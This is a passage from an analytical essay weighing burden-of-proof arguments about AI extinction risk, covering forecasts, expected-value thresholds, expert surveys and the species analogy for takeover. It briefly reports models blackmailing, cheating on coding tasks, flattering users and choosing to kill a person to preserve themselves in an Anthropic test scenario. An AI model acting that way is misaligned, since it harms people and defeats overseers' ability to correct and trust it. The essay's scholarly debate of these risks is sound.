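The cookie example is persuasive partly because people have safely eaten a great many cookies from colleagues, and there is no comparable record for superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues' demand for predictions about existing systems is still fair, and Yudkowsky and Soares try to meet it. On their book's website, they list six kinds of misbehaviour by current models, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery, which they say their theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these behaviours are distinctly human, and that the list therefore supports the opposite theory.

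That is a good reply, but it is hard to reconcile with the main charge, that the theory is compatible with everything. If human-like blackmail counts against the theory, then the theory is testable and may have failed a test. Barnett and colleagues are more consistent when they complain that Yudkowsky and Soares say after every surprise that their theory allowed for it. They say the pair didn't foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make such capable models behave in a friendly way. This is a reason to trust the pair's foresight less, though failing to predict something is a smaller mistake than predicting the opposite.

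Some predictions by people who warn of catastrophe could have failed but so far haven't. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the idea, credited to Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2014) among others, that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself, because it can't achieve the goal once it has been switched off. Capable models might never have shown any sign of this, but several chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario from Anthropic, which is on Yudkowsky and Soares's list. The setting was artificial, and Barnett and colleagues stress that harmful behaviour of this kind is rare. Hinton says that people used to dismiss rogue agents that talk to each other as science fiction, and that "it's all happened". A sceptic can accept both examples and still expect engineers to correct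 such behaviour before it becomes dangerous.

Other warnings are hard to refute even when they give a date. Homeland Security Newswire cites one from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote on 12 September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. If nothing has happened by September 2027, he can fairly answer that he only said "could". El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, attributes to Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the scenario *AI 2027* the bolder claim that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. That claim could be proved false, but only after ten years, and if it is true there may be nobody left to confirm it.

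The same test applies to the optimists. An observation helps people choose between two theories only if it is more likely under one than the other. If Yudkowsky and Andreessen both expect weaker systems to be polite most of the time, polite chatbots don't favor either view. It is also fair to ask Andreessen his own question. What could he observe, before a superintelligence exists, that would make him give up the belief that AI will not destroy the world?

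### The record of failed forecasts

Andreessen says that every important technology, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a panic that it would end the world or destroy society. He recommends the Pessimists Archive, which collects such scares, but concedes that many new technologies did have bad results. Alan Jacobs, annotating the essay, asks whether anyone correctly predicted those results and, if so, where those people appear in the archive. A collection of false alarms would leave out Frances Kelsey, whose doubts about thalidomide proved right.

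The record of extinction forecasts is even less informative. All of them have failed so far, but if one had come true, nobody would be left to count it. People would therefore see only failures whether the warnings had been foolish or humanity had been lucky. Still, sincere, widespread alarm is poor evidence by itself, since people have felt it about electric light.

Huang's version concerns one man's record. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who share his distrust of extinction forecasts, explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* why such records can't settle the matter. Someone with a superb record of predicting elections wouldn't deserve belief if she predicted, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, because nobody has reason to think her skill extends to that question. By the same reasoning, a forecaster's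 past mistakes on other subjects shouldn't count for much against a prediction of extinction.

They add a mathematical reason. Suppose two people forecast many events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same, except that she never goes below 1 per cent, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. F and G differ on only one event in a hundred, and even there the usual scoring rules penalise G very little. Under the logarithmic rule, F's average advantage is roughly the square of G's 1 per cent floor, or one in 10,000. The number of forecasts needed to distinguish an advantage from chance variation grows with the inverse square of its size, so it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95 per cent chance of outscoring G, or about a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule.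 In practice, nobody, including Huang judging Hinton, can learn from the scores whether a forecaster exaggerates rare disasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that quoted probabilities of extinction are guesses, because no similar past events or reliable theory support them. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and expert forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, but the median AI expert still put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. This is a strong objection to basing a policy on any one figure, but it doesn't by itself favour the low figures. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are inflated, partly because people who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers and so to be included in surveys of experts.

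### Which claim is the extraordinary one?

Homeland Security Newswire says of warnings like Amodei's that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", and Reason's reviewer says the same of Yudkowsky and Soares. A claim is extraordinary in this sense if its *prior probability*, the probability it had before the evidence came in, is very low. The strength of the evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Someone who starts by giving catastrophe a one-in-10,000 chance needs a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 to reach even odds, while starting at Alexander's 33 per cent requires a ratio of only two.

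The slogan is correct, but people can't settle anything with it until they agree on the prior. Alexander shows how easily they can disagree. One person counts a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, none of which wiped out humanity, and gets a prior of about zero. Another counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one, and gets about 100 per cent. Alexander trusts neither count, and says choosing between them requires an argument about which comparison is better.

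The two sides also disagree about which claim is extraordinary. Reason's reviewer says it is the claim that researchers will inevitably build machines that inevitably kill everyone, while those who warn of catastrophe say it is the claim that people could indefinitely control something that thinks far better than they do. Andreessen makes extraordinary claims of his own. He predicts an "infinitely patient" AI tutor for every child and thinks AI may be the best thing our civilisation has ever created. Yet Jacobs points out that he describes AI as a computer program like any other when he wants to dismiss the danger. A sceptic who doubts that anyone will soon build a superintelligence has a more consistent case for a low prior probability of catastrophe, because she doesn't expect the extraordinary benefits either.

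### The size of the harm, and Hinton's bus

Homeland Security Newswire argues more persuasively that an outcome's severity is little evidence of its probability. When the possible outcome is extinction, almost any sacrifice to prevent it starts to look tolerable, and people can forget to ask how likely extinction is. But severity affects how likely a disaster has to be before people should act on it, as it did for the bridge inspector. It may also affect who should do the checking. In the article's own example, scientists on the atomic bomb project themselves calculated whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

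Hinton replied to Huang in October 2026 that if you were told a bus had a 10 per cent chance of crashing, you wouldn't get on it. He denied that he was predicting extinction. "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk," he said, in an interview that Common Dreams quotes. The burden on those who warn is therefore lighter than Huang assumes, because a passenger doesn't need to believe that the bus will crash to stay off it. Someone who starts with a probability of one in 10,000 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 100 to reach 1 per cent, and most people would also stay off a bus with a 1 per cent chance of crashing.

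The bus comparison doesn't explain where the 10 per cent comes from. A bus company can inspect the brakes and count past crashes, but Hinton's figure is a personal judgement. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside AI laboratories may use "10 per cent" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear it as a safety warning, as if Boeing's head of safety had said it before takeoff. Passengers should get off if a mechanic says the brakes fail one time in ten, but if the figure comes from a passenger who has never seen this kind of bus before, they should probably wait, and they should send for a mechanic.

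Staying off a bus also requires little sacrifice, and it protects whoever stays off. Refusing to build superintelligence might mean giving up cures, and those who refuse are still at risk if another company goes ahead. The comparison also doesn't help if the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, because acting on such a small chance is much more controversial when the possible harm is vast.

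Huang and Hinton may disagree less than they appear to. In the same podcast interview, Huang said that AI laboratories that lack control should not release products. Under that rule, someone has to establish whether a laboratory has control, and the laboratory has most of the evidence.

### What restrictions cost now

The remaining argument is that restrictions do harm now to prevent a harm that may never come. In a manifesto quoted by Fortune (2023), Andreessen wrote that "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the preventable deaths a form of murder. If a restriction delays a cancer drug, people will die who could have lived, and whoever proposes the restriction should take those deaths into account. But these deaths are also a forecast. Andreessen's claim covers any deceleration, so he would need to show that even a week's delay to a chatbot causes deaths.

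Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger argument, about what governments may do. They say that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, especially when the limits hurt some people more than others. A ban on releasing open AI models, for example, would mainly hurt the people and companies that stood to benefit from them. They conclude that the "burden of evidence" is "asymmetric", and that anyone who wants restrictions because of a high estimate of the risk must justify the estimate. This rule doesn't depend on AI being safe. A supporter of the developer-burden view could answer that a company also acts on a controversial belief when it assumes its system won't kill anyone, and that other people suffer if it is wrong.

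The two are also more confident than their argument justifies. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. In a comment on the essay, a reader asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. The two want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader added that such policies should also help if the risk is high.

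Some critics think that talking about extinction is itself harmful. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie warn in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* that it may keep people from dealing with the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, set out this argument step by step and found its causal claims poorly supported. One of those claims is that talk of extinction attracts investment in AI. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the alarm.

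## The view that probabilities and costs should be weighed, with no burden on either side

Supporters of the weighing view put the burden of proof on neither side, and would build a superintelligence only if the expected gain exceeded the expected loss. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to take the danger seriously, takes this approach in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that never building it isn't safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day.

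### A burden of proof as a probability threshold

Suppose that building brings a benefit *b* if all goes well and a harm *h* if it ends in catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is *p*. The expected gain is (1 − *p*) × *b* and the expected loss is *p* × *h*. The gain is larger only if

*p* < *b* / (*b* + *h*).

If *b* is 1 and *h* is 99, building is worthwhile only when the chance of catastrophe is below 1 per cent. With *h* at 9 the threshold rises to 10 per cent, and with *h* at 999 it drops to 0.1 per cent. Only the ratio of *h* to *b* matters, so the units are arbitrary. Someone who thinks a 1 per cent risk is too high is in effect judging that catastrophe would be more than 99 times as bad as success would be good.

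On the weighing view, a burden of proof on action amounts to a threshold of this kind. The inspector who keeps the bridge closed at a 5 per cent risk of collapse acts as if a collapse would be more than 19 times as bad as an open bridge is good. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

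Each camp's position also implies a threshold for the acceptable probability of catastrophe. People who demand a guarantee of safety set it at zero, which makes sense only if the harm is infinite or the benefit is nothing. Those who would stop a company only once catastrophe was more likely than not set it at 50 per cent, which treats the harm of extinction as no greater than the benefit of success. Few people on either side would defend those valuations if they were stated this way.

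### When a delay is worth its cost

A company can also build later, and this may be the best choice even when the risk is low enough that building now is better than never building. If a delay causes a loss of *c* and lowers the chance of catastrophe from *p*₁ to *p*₂, waiting is better than building now when (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × (*b* + *h*) is greater than *c*. When the harm is much larger than the benefit, this product is roughly the fall in risk times the harm. With *b* = 1 and *h* = 99 again, a risk of 0.8 per cent is already below the threshold. A delay that reduced it to 0.5 per cent would still be worthwhile if the loss were less than 0.3, or 30 per cent of the whole benefit.

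Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, calculates how long to wait before building a superintelligence if all that matters is whether humanity survives. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but also leaves humanity exposed to nuclear war, engineered plagues and other dangers that a superintelligence might help to prevent. Suppose the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, and the other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity in any year. When the AI risk is 5 per cent, another year of waiting removes half a percentage point of it and adds only a tenth of a point of other risk. The two balance when the AI risk is about 1 per cent, so building then gives humanity the best chance of survival.

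A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war faces more danger than humanity as a whole does, so it would rationally accept a larger AI risk. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could therefore make extinction more likely, if it lowered the risk enough to tempt such a government to build superintelligent AI but not enough to make building it wise for everyone else.

Bostrom counts the years of life of people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the health of a 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Success adds 1,360 years and failure takes away 40, so building superintelligence raises average life expectancy if the chance of failure is below 1,360/1,400, or 97 per cent. Even if success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent. He compares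 building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

Because AI may become safer over time, Bostrom also calculates how long people should wait before launching superintelligence. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* put the best delay at about eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, and at more than nine years if it starts at 50 per cent and falls at the same rate. If safety never improves, they show that people should launch immediately even at a 95 per cent risk, because they would gain nothing by waiting. This last result depends on how Bostrom values future years of life. When he values each year 3 per cent less for every year further off it lies, the best choice at a 50 per cent risk without safety progress is never to launch. He recommends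 moving quickly until a capable system exists and then pausing for months or a few years before its full release, since researchers learn fastest when they can study the real system. That advice is good only if they can study it safely, which Yampolskiy doubts.

The short delays also depend on a simplification. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years of life into a one-in-40 chance of dying every year, starting now. The actual death rate is less than a third of that, since 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population. Most people are young enough to survive a delay of several years. In the example where the risk starts at 20 per cent, his formula implies launching after eight months, when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. With the actual death rate and his other assumptions unchanged, the formula implies waiting roughly ten years, until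 the risk is about 6 or 7 per cent.

### Future generations and the people alive now

For the same rate of safety progress, Binder's answer is 1 per cent and Bostrom's is 19 per cent, mainly because Binder counts the survival of humanity, including everyone who might yet be born, while Bostrom counts only existing people. Bostrom leaves out future generations deliberately, and says that his models don't by themselves support any policy. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is unconvinced by this disclaimer and holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first. He also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He thinks most people wouldn't accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, though it is easy to believe.

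Matthew Barnett, one of the three writers who compared fear of AI to suspicion of a colleague's cookies, disputes the appeal to future generations. The usual case for delay is that extinction would destroy nearly all the future's potential value, so even a slight fall in its probability is worth a delay of some years. Barnett replies that an AI that killed everyone, unlike an asteroid, might go on to build its own civilisation. *Utilitarians* judge a choice by the total wellbeing it produces, whoever enjoys it, so they shouldn't care whether that civilisation is human. To prefer a human future, they would need some reason to expect less wellbeing among AIs, perhaps because AIs aren't conscious or would pursue worse goals. Barnett accepts that somebody could make such a case, but says that advocates of delay seldom do, and suspects they simply prefer the human species.

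He agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time, but those people might also live much longer if AI sped up medicine. For them, he thinks it is pragmatic to go faster if the risk is below about 15 per cent, and rational to delay if it is above about 50 per cent.

Barnett is right that the argument needs a premise about the value of an AI civilisation. But he doesn't show that one would be as good as ours, and he recommends suspending judgement. That uncertainty seems a reason to wait, because humanity could still hand the future to AI later but couldn't take it back if it were extinct. His objection also doesn't apply to people who aren't utilitarians, or who, like Tegmark, can base their case on the eight billion people already alive.

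Even people who agree on all these values can disagree about how much a delay lowers the risk. The yearly rate of safety progress is the second most important input in Binder's and Bostrom's models, after the initial risk, and nobody has measured it. Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. It could come too early and discredit later calls to pause, or push the work into military programmes and less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, so AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended. If such effects were strong enough, the delay would increase the risk, making *p*₂ higher than *p*₁.

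### The precautionary principle

People who distrust these calculations often appeal to the *precautionary principle*. Its weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992 and which says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. A supporter of weighing can accept this, since the threshold formula often calls for caution at a probability far below certainty. The strong form applies the developer-burden view to every technology. It appears in the Wingspread Statement of 1998, in which a group of scientists and campaigners said that the proponent of a possibly harmful activity should bear the burden of proof.

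The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. A superintelligence might kill everyone, but banning it might leave people to die in a pandemic it could have stopped, so nobody can prove that a ban is safe either.

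Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes, and the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to specify when extreme caution makes sense. *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) adapts John Rawls's *maximin* rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner thinks this is reasonable when people have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option secures, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. He adds that the feared outcome must be realistic, since otherwise people could invent a disaster to block anything.

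Superintelligence plausibly meets the condition about probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against restrictions on the grounds that extinction estimates are guesses, but under this condition that point supports caution. Extinction is also an outcome that hardly anyone could accept. People dispute whether it is realistic, however, and those who warn of it would have to produce enough evidence that it is, much as a defendant must produce some evidence of self-defence.

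The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. A healthy 25-year-old in a rich country might care little about the extra benefits of superintelligence, but a patient who would die within a year under the cautious option might care about them more than almost anything else. The condition is easier to meet for a delay than for a permanent ban, because most people would still get the benefits later. The cautious option must also have a tolerable worst case. If nuclear war or an engineered plague could end humanity while it waits, maximin doesn't clearly favour waiting, and people still have to compare probabilities.

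### Tiny probabilities of enormous harms

The main objection to weighing is that a large enough harm can outweigh anything. If *b* is 1 and *h* is a trillion, the threshold is about one in a trillion, and no engineer could show that a risk is that small. Bostrom described the general problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magical powers to repay Pascal many times over. Pascal thinks the chance of this is minute, so the mugger keeps increasing the promised reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet.

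Arguments about extinction can take the same form. Bostrom once calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives, because so many people might live in the future. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking this calculation literally. It could also justify opposite policies, since someone who thinks superintelligence has a tiny chance of saving those future people from some other disaster could use the same numbers to argue for building it at once.

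People who warn about AI usually reply that the probabilities in dispute aren't tiny. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, denies that his argument rests on a tiny probability of an enormous harm, and puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 100 years at near 10 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of harm offsets a 90 per cent chance of benefit if the harm is nine times as large as the benefit, so concern can be justified without counting trillions of future people.

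### What surveys of the probability show

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026, in Hungarian) reports that the median researcher saw a 10 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The mean was 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, about half of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10 per cent and about a quarter gave at least 25 per cent.

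These figures have several weaknesses. The question combines extinction with loss of power, so the figure for extinction alone should be lower. Only about one in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. On the other hand, the group thinks its sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, because they now publish less. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a large association of AI researchers, refused to take part in an earlier round, and says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions take an "AI-doomer" perspective. In response to a related worry, AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, but that figure excludes people like Dietterich, who read the questions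 and never started.

The wording of questions also has a large effect. In the latest round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not give a 50% chance that machines would be able to automate every occupation until 2098. The two questions are so similar in meaning that the 56-year gap is hard to explain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, raises the same concern as Narayanan and Kapoor, that surveys over-represent people who expect a lot from AI.

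Self-selection can change the answers even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before the event, gave a median answer between 40 and 60 per cent, about ten times the researchers' median in 2023. Individual estimates from the industry call for the same caution. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects higher figures, including about 50 per cent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Irving gave his estimate in a series of interviews by the campaigning group Palisade Research, which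 found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (in Czech).

These flaws could easily have made the survey figures several times too high, but probably not a million times. Even the expert forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.38 per cent. So the comparison with Pascal's mugger fails, unless all these people are guessing about something they know nothing about. Even if everyone agrees that the risk isn't tiny, the decision still depends on how large it is. With *b* at 1 and *h* at 99, building would be acceptable at the forecasters' 0.38 per cent but not at the AI experts' 3 per cent.

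Someone who doesn't know whom to believe should average the estimates, weighting each by how much she trusts it. If she is 90 per cent confident that the sceptics are right and the risk is zero, and gives the remaining 10 per cent to Scott Alexander's estimate of 33 per cent, her own estimate is 3.3 per cent. To get below 1 per cent, she would have to be about 97 per cent sure that the sceptics are right. This method makes it hard for an undecided person to reach a very low estimate, though a sceptic will say that it gives too much influence to whoever makes the most alarming claim.

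### Who pays for the evidence, and who decides

Such calculations can show that more evidence would be valuable. Suppose that *b* is 1, *h* is 99, and the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 3 per cent. The average risk is 1.55 per cent, so nobody should build. Half the time, a perfect test would show that the risk was 0.1 per cent, and building would then have an expected value of 0.9. The test is therefore worth up to 0.45, almost half the benefit of success. Real tests are much less informative. In one that Bostrom models, a system's probability of failing equals its true risk, so a system with a 10 per cent risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20 per cent risk passes eight times in ten. A pass therefore favours the lower risk by a likelihood ratio of only 1.125.

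The calculation doesn't determine who should pay for the test, which would benefit the public as well as the company. The threshold formula also leaves out the incentive that a burden of proof can give a company to look for dangers.

Somebody also has to choose *b* and *h* for the formula, and people have different interests. Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to gain from an earlier launch, and the young and comfortable to gain from a later one. A company's owners may value success far more than the public does. If everybody values the harm at 99, but success is worth 10 to the owners and 1 to the public, the owners will accept a risk of up to 9 per cent, while the public will accept only 1 per cent.

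Häggström would therefore ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. No such worldwide vote exists. In a Politico poll of 2,100 American adults in September 2026, 48 per cent wanted to pause the development of advanced AI and 31 per cent wanted to continue, according to Kommersant's *Politico* (in Russian). Researchers seem to hold similar views. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of them favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Neither result binds a company, which can still use its own estimate of the risk and its own values for *b* and *h* unless a law gives the decision to somebody else.

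## The argument from humans' power over less intelligent species

Calculations like these need a starting estimate of the risk, and many people who fear superintelligence base theirs on humans' power over other animals. A gorilla is far stronger than a person, but people decide how much forest is left for gorillas. Supporters of the species analogy expect a superintelligence to have similar power over us.

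### Gorillas, sparrows and a second species

The comparison is older than computers. In Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, a country has banned machines after a civil war because people feared that humans would one day rank below machines, as animals rank below humans. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, recounts that the computing pioneer Alan Turing mentioned the novel in a 1951 lecture and said we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage.

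Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known modern form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He observes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and expects our fate to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. The book opens with a fable about sparrows who are tired of building nests and decide to find an owl's egg or an abandoned chick and raise it to help them. One sparrow asks whether they should learn to tame owls first. Another answers that finding an egg will be hard enough, and most of the flock flies off to look for one. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished. In a later remark, which AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes, he asks why chimpanzees haven't switched humanity off, since they have reason to. He answers that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would do this much better.

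Russell asks whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy once some machines are substantially more intelligent than humans, and he calls this the *gorilla problem*. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally started the line that led to humans, and gorillas now have, he writes, "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

Others call it the "second species" argument. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo (2020) argues that humans control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If AIs become better than humans at this and don't want to obey, humanity might become the second most powerful "species" on Earth. In *Gentleness and the artificial other*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) reduces the argument to the premise that advanced AIs would be like a second advanced species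 more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary." He admits that this is "very far from airtight logic", but often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk.

In a BBC radio interview that Common Dreams (2025) quotes, Geoffrey Hinton asked for examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He said there were very few and named one, a baby controlling its mother. LBC, a British radio station, reports that he also said an adult could easily get a group of three-year-olds to give up power by promising them free candy for a week.

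### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Humans dominate other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. A superintelligence would be more intelligent than humans.
3. So what happened to humans would depend on what the superintelligence chose to do.
4. Its choices would not favour humans.
5. So humans would probably lose control of their future, or die.

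The gorilla example is evidence mainly for step 3, that we would depend on the machine's choices. It is much weaker evidence for step 4, because a gorilla's life depends on people whether it meets a poacher or a park ranger. The AI Impacts summary combines the two steps, moving directly from human dominance to the conclusion that people would lose control of the future and that the future would lose most of its value.

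Step 4 makes a large difference to the result. Suppose that someone who has thought about gorillas is 90 per cent sure that a superintelligence would decide our fate. She can't work out from gorillas how likely it is to choose badly for us. If she thinks the chance is 10 per cent, her estimate of disaster should be 9 per cent, but if she thinks it is 90 per cent, her estimate should be 81 per cent.

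Russell agrees that the gorilla problem isn't enough. If unease about cleverer machines were all people had to go on, he writes, the only plausible response would be to ban human-level AI. He disliked that option in 2019, and said that anyone who proposed an end to AI research was "going to have to do a lot of convincing". So he supports step 4 separately, with what he calls the *King Midas problem*. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and starved because his food did too. Russell thinks people can't state their purposes completely either. In his example, a superintelligence asked to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours within weeks, because that is the quickest way to test millions of possible drugs.

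Today's language models would understand that nobody wants cancer cured like that, so the story is less convincing than it was in 2019. But a system can understand what people want without having the same goals, and Russell's argument could still hold if training can produce such a system.

Ngo divides his own version of the argument into four claims and ranks his confidence in each, assuming the earlier ones are true. He is most confident that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, and next most confident that these AIs would gain control if their goals conflicted with ours. He is less sure that their goals would conflict with ours by default, and least sure that they would be autonomous agents with large-scale goals. The species analogy is therefore most useful for claims he already finds fairly easy to believe.

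He also distinguishes how likely the argument is to be right from how seriously people should take it. He borrows an example from Russell in which a message from space announces that aliens will land within the next century. People could doubt both the message and the aliens' hostility and still think that preparing was worth a great deal of effort. In legal terms, this amounts to claiming that the argument has met the burden of production but not the burden of persuasion. Ngo warns against using the same reasoning for a probability far below 1 per cent.

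### When an analogy is good evidence

In the eighteenth century, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might well have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun, get their light from it and obey the same law of gravity. But a planet can share all these features and still have no liquid water. Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), therefore required that the shared features be causally connected to the outcome in the familiar case, and that the known differences not break that connection. Paul Bartha, in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), requires whoever makes the argument to state the connection explicitly and show that it could plausibly hold in the new case.

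Some common objections to the species analogy fail this test. One is that AI isn't alive and belongs to no species. Another, from the engineer on the imaginary panel, is that nobody could learn anything about software from gorillas. But being alive didn't give humans power over gorillas, which are also alive. Having hands probably did help. A system without hands would need to operate machines or pay people to act for it, but that may not be a large obstacle.

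It is harder to say what did give humans their power, because there is only one species to learn from. AI Impacts records the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but haven't obviously dominated them. A supporter can reply that intelligence brings dominance only above some threshold, such as the ability to invent and improve tools. That is plausible, but it weakens the comparison, because gorillas are below the threshold, whereas humans and a superintelligence would both be above it.

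### Intelligence or accumulated culture?

Magnus Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, bases his main objection on this difference. He doubts that individual brains explain human power. Chimpanzees have better working memory than humans and can apparently beat them at some video games, including ones with complex mazes. Early humans could presumably have learned modern science, but they had nobody to teach it. Humans gained their power over thousands of years, through language and through tools that people inherited and improved. Vinding calls these advances "zero-to-one" differences, which can happen only once. A superintelligence could improve our physics, but it couldn't repeat the step from having no physics to having some.

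He concludes that we would understand a superintelligence far better than chimpanzees understand us. We already have physics, economics and game theory, which would also apply to it. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks goldfish fail to understand people mainly because goldfish seem incapable of any abstract thought.

Vinding also uses chess to argue that the best humans may be closer to the limits of ability than people imagine. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results. An early beginner has about 300 points, the highest human rating ever is 2,882, and estimates for the best possible machine are around 3,600. So the best human is more than 2,500 points above the beginner and only about 700 below the machine.

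These figures are less reassuring than they look. Every 400 Elo points multiply the stronger player's odds by ten, so a 700-point lead means odds of about 56 to 1. In a contest for control, humans would care whether they lost, not how far ahead of a beginner they were. Understanding the opponent might not save them either, since a club player can follow a commentator's explanation of the world champion's moves and still lose to him every time.

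The point about culture also creates a problem for Vinding. An AI doesn't have to build up a culture from nothing, because developers train it on much of what humans have written. It may also pass on new knowledge much faster than people do. Hinton explains, in remarks that MIT Sloan reports, that many copies of a model can run on different hardware, and that when one copy learns something, all the others have that knowledge too, whereas teaching another person quantum mechanics takes a long time. Ngo expects copying and cultural learning among AIs to be important in the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. Turing made a similar point in 1951, saying that machines would not die and could talk to each other to sharpen their wits. If humans have power over gorillas because they share knowledge, a large population of AIs could have more of that advantage than we do.

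Copying has limits, because every copy needs chips and electricity, which humans currently provide. Gorillas never had that kind of control over humans. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding repeats the software engineer Ramez Naam's example of Intel, whose growth slowed as it got larger even though its chips help its engineers design better ones. Elsewhere, Vinding distinguishes mental ability from the ability to achieve goals in general, two meanings of "intelligence" that people often confuse. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. Most machines already reach 15 to 40 per cent of the greatest efficiency that physics allows, so nobody could double their efficiency more than a couple of times.

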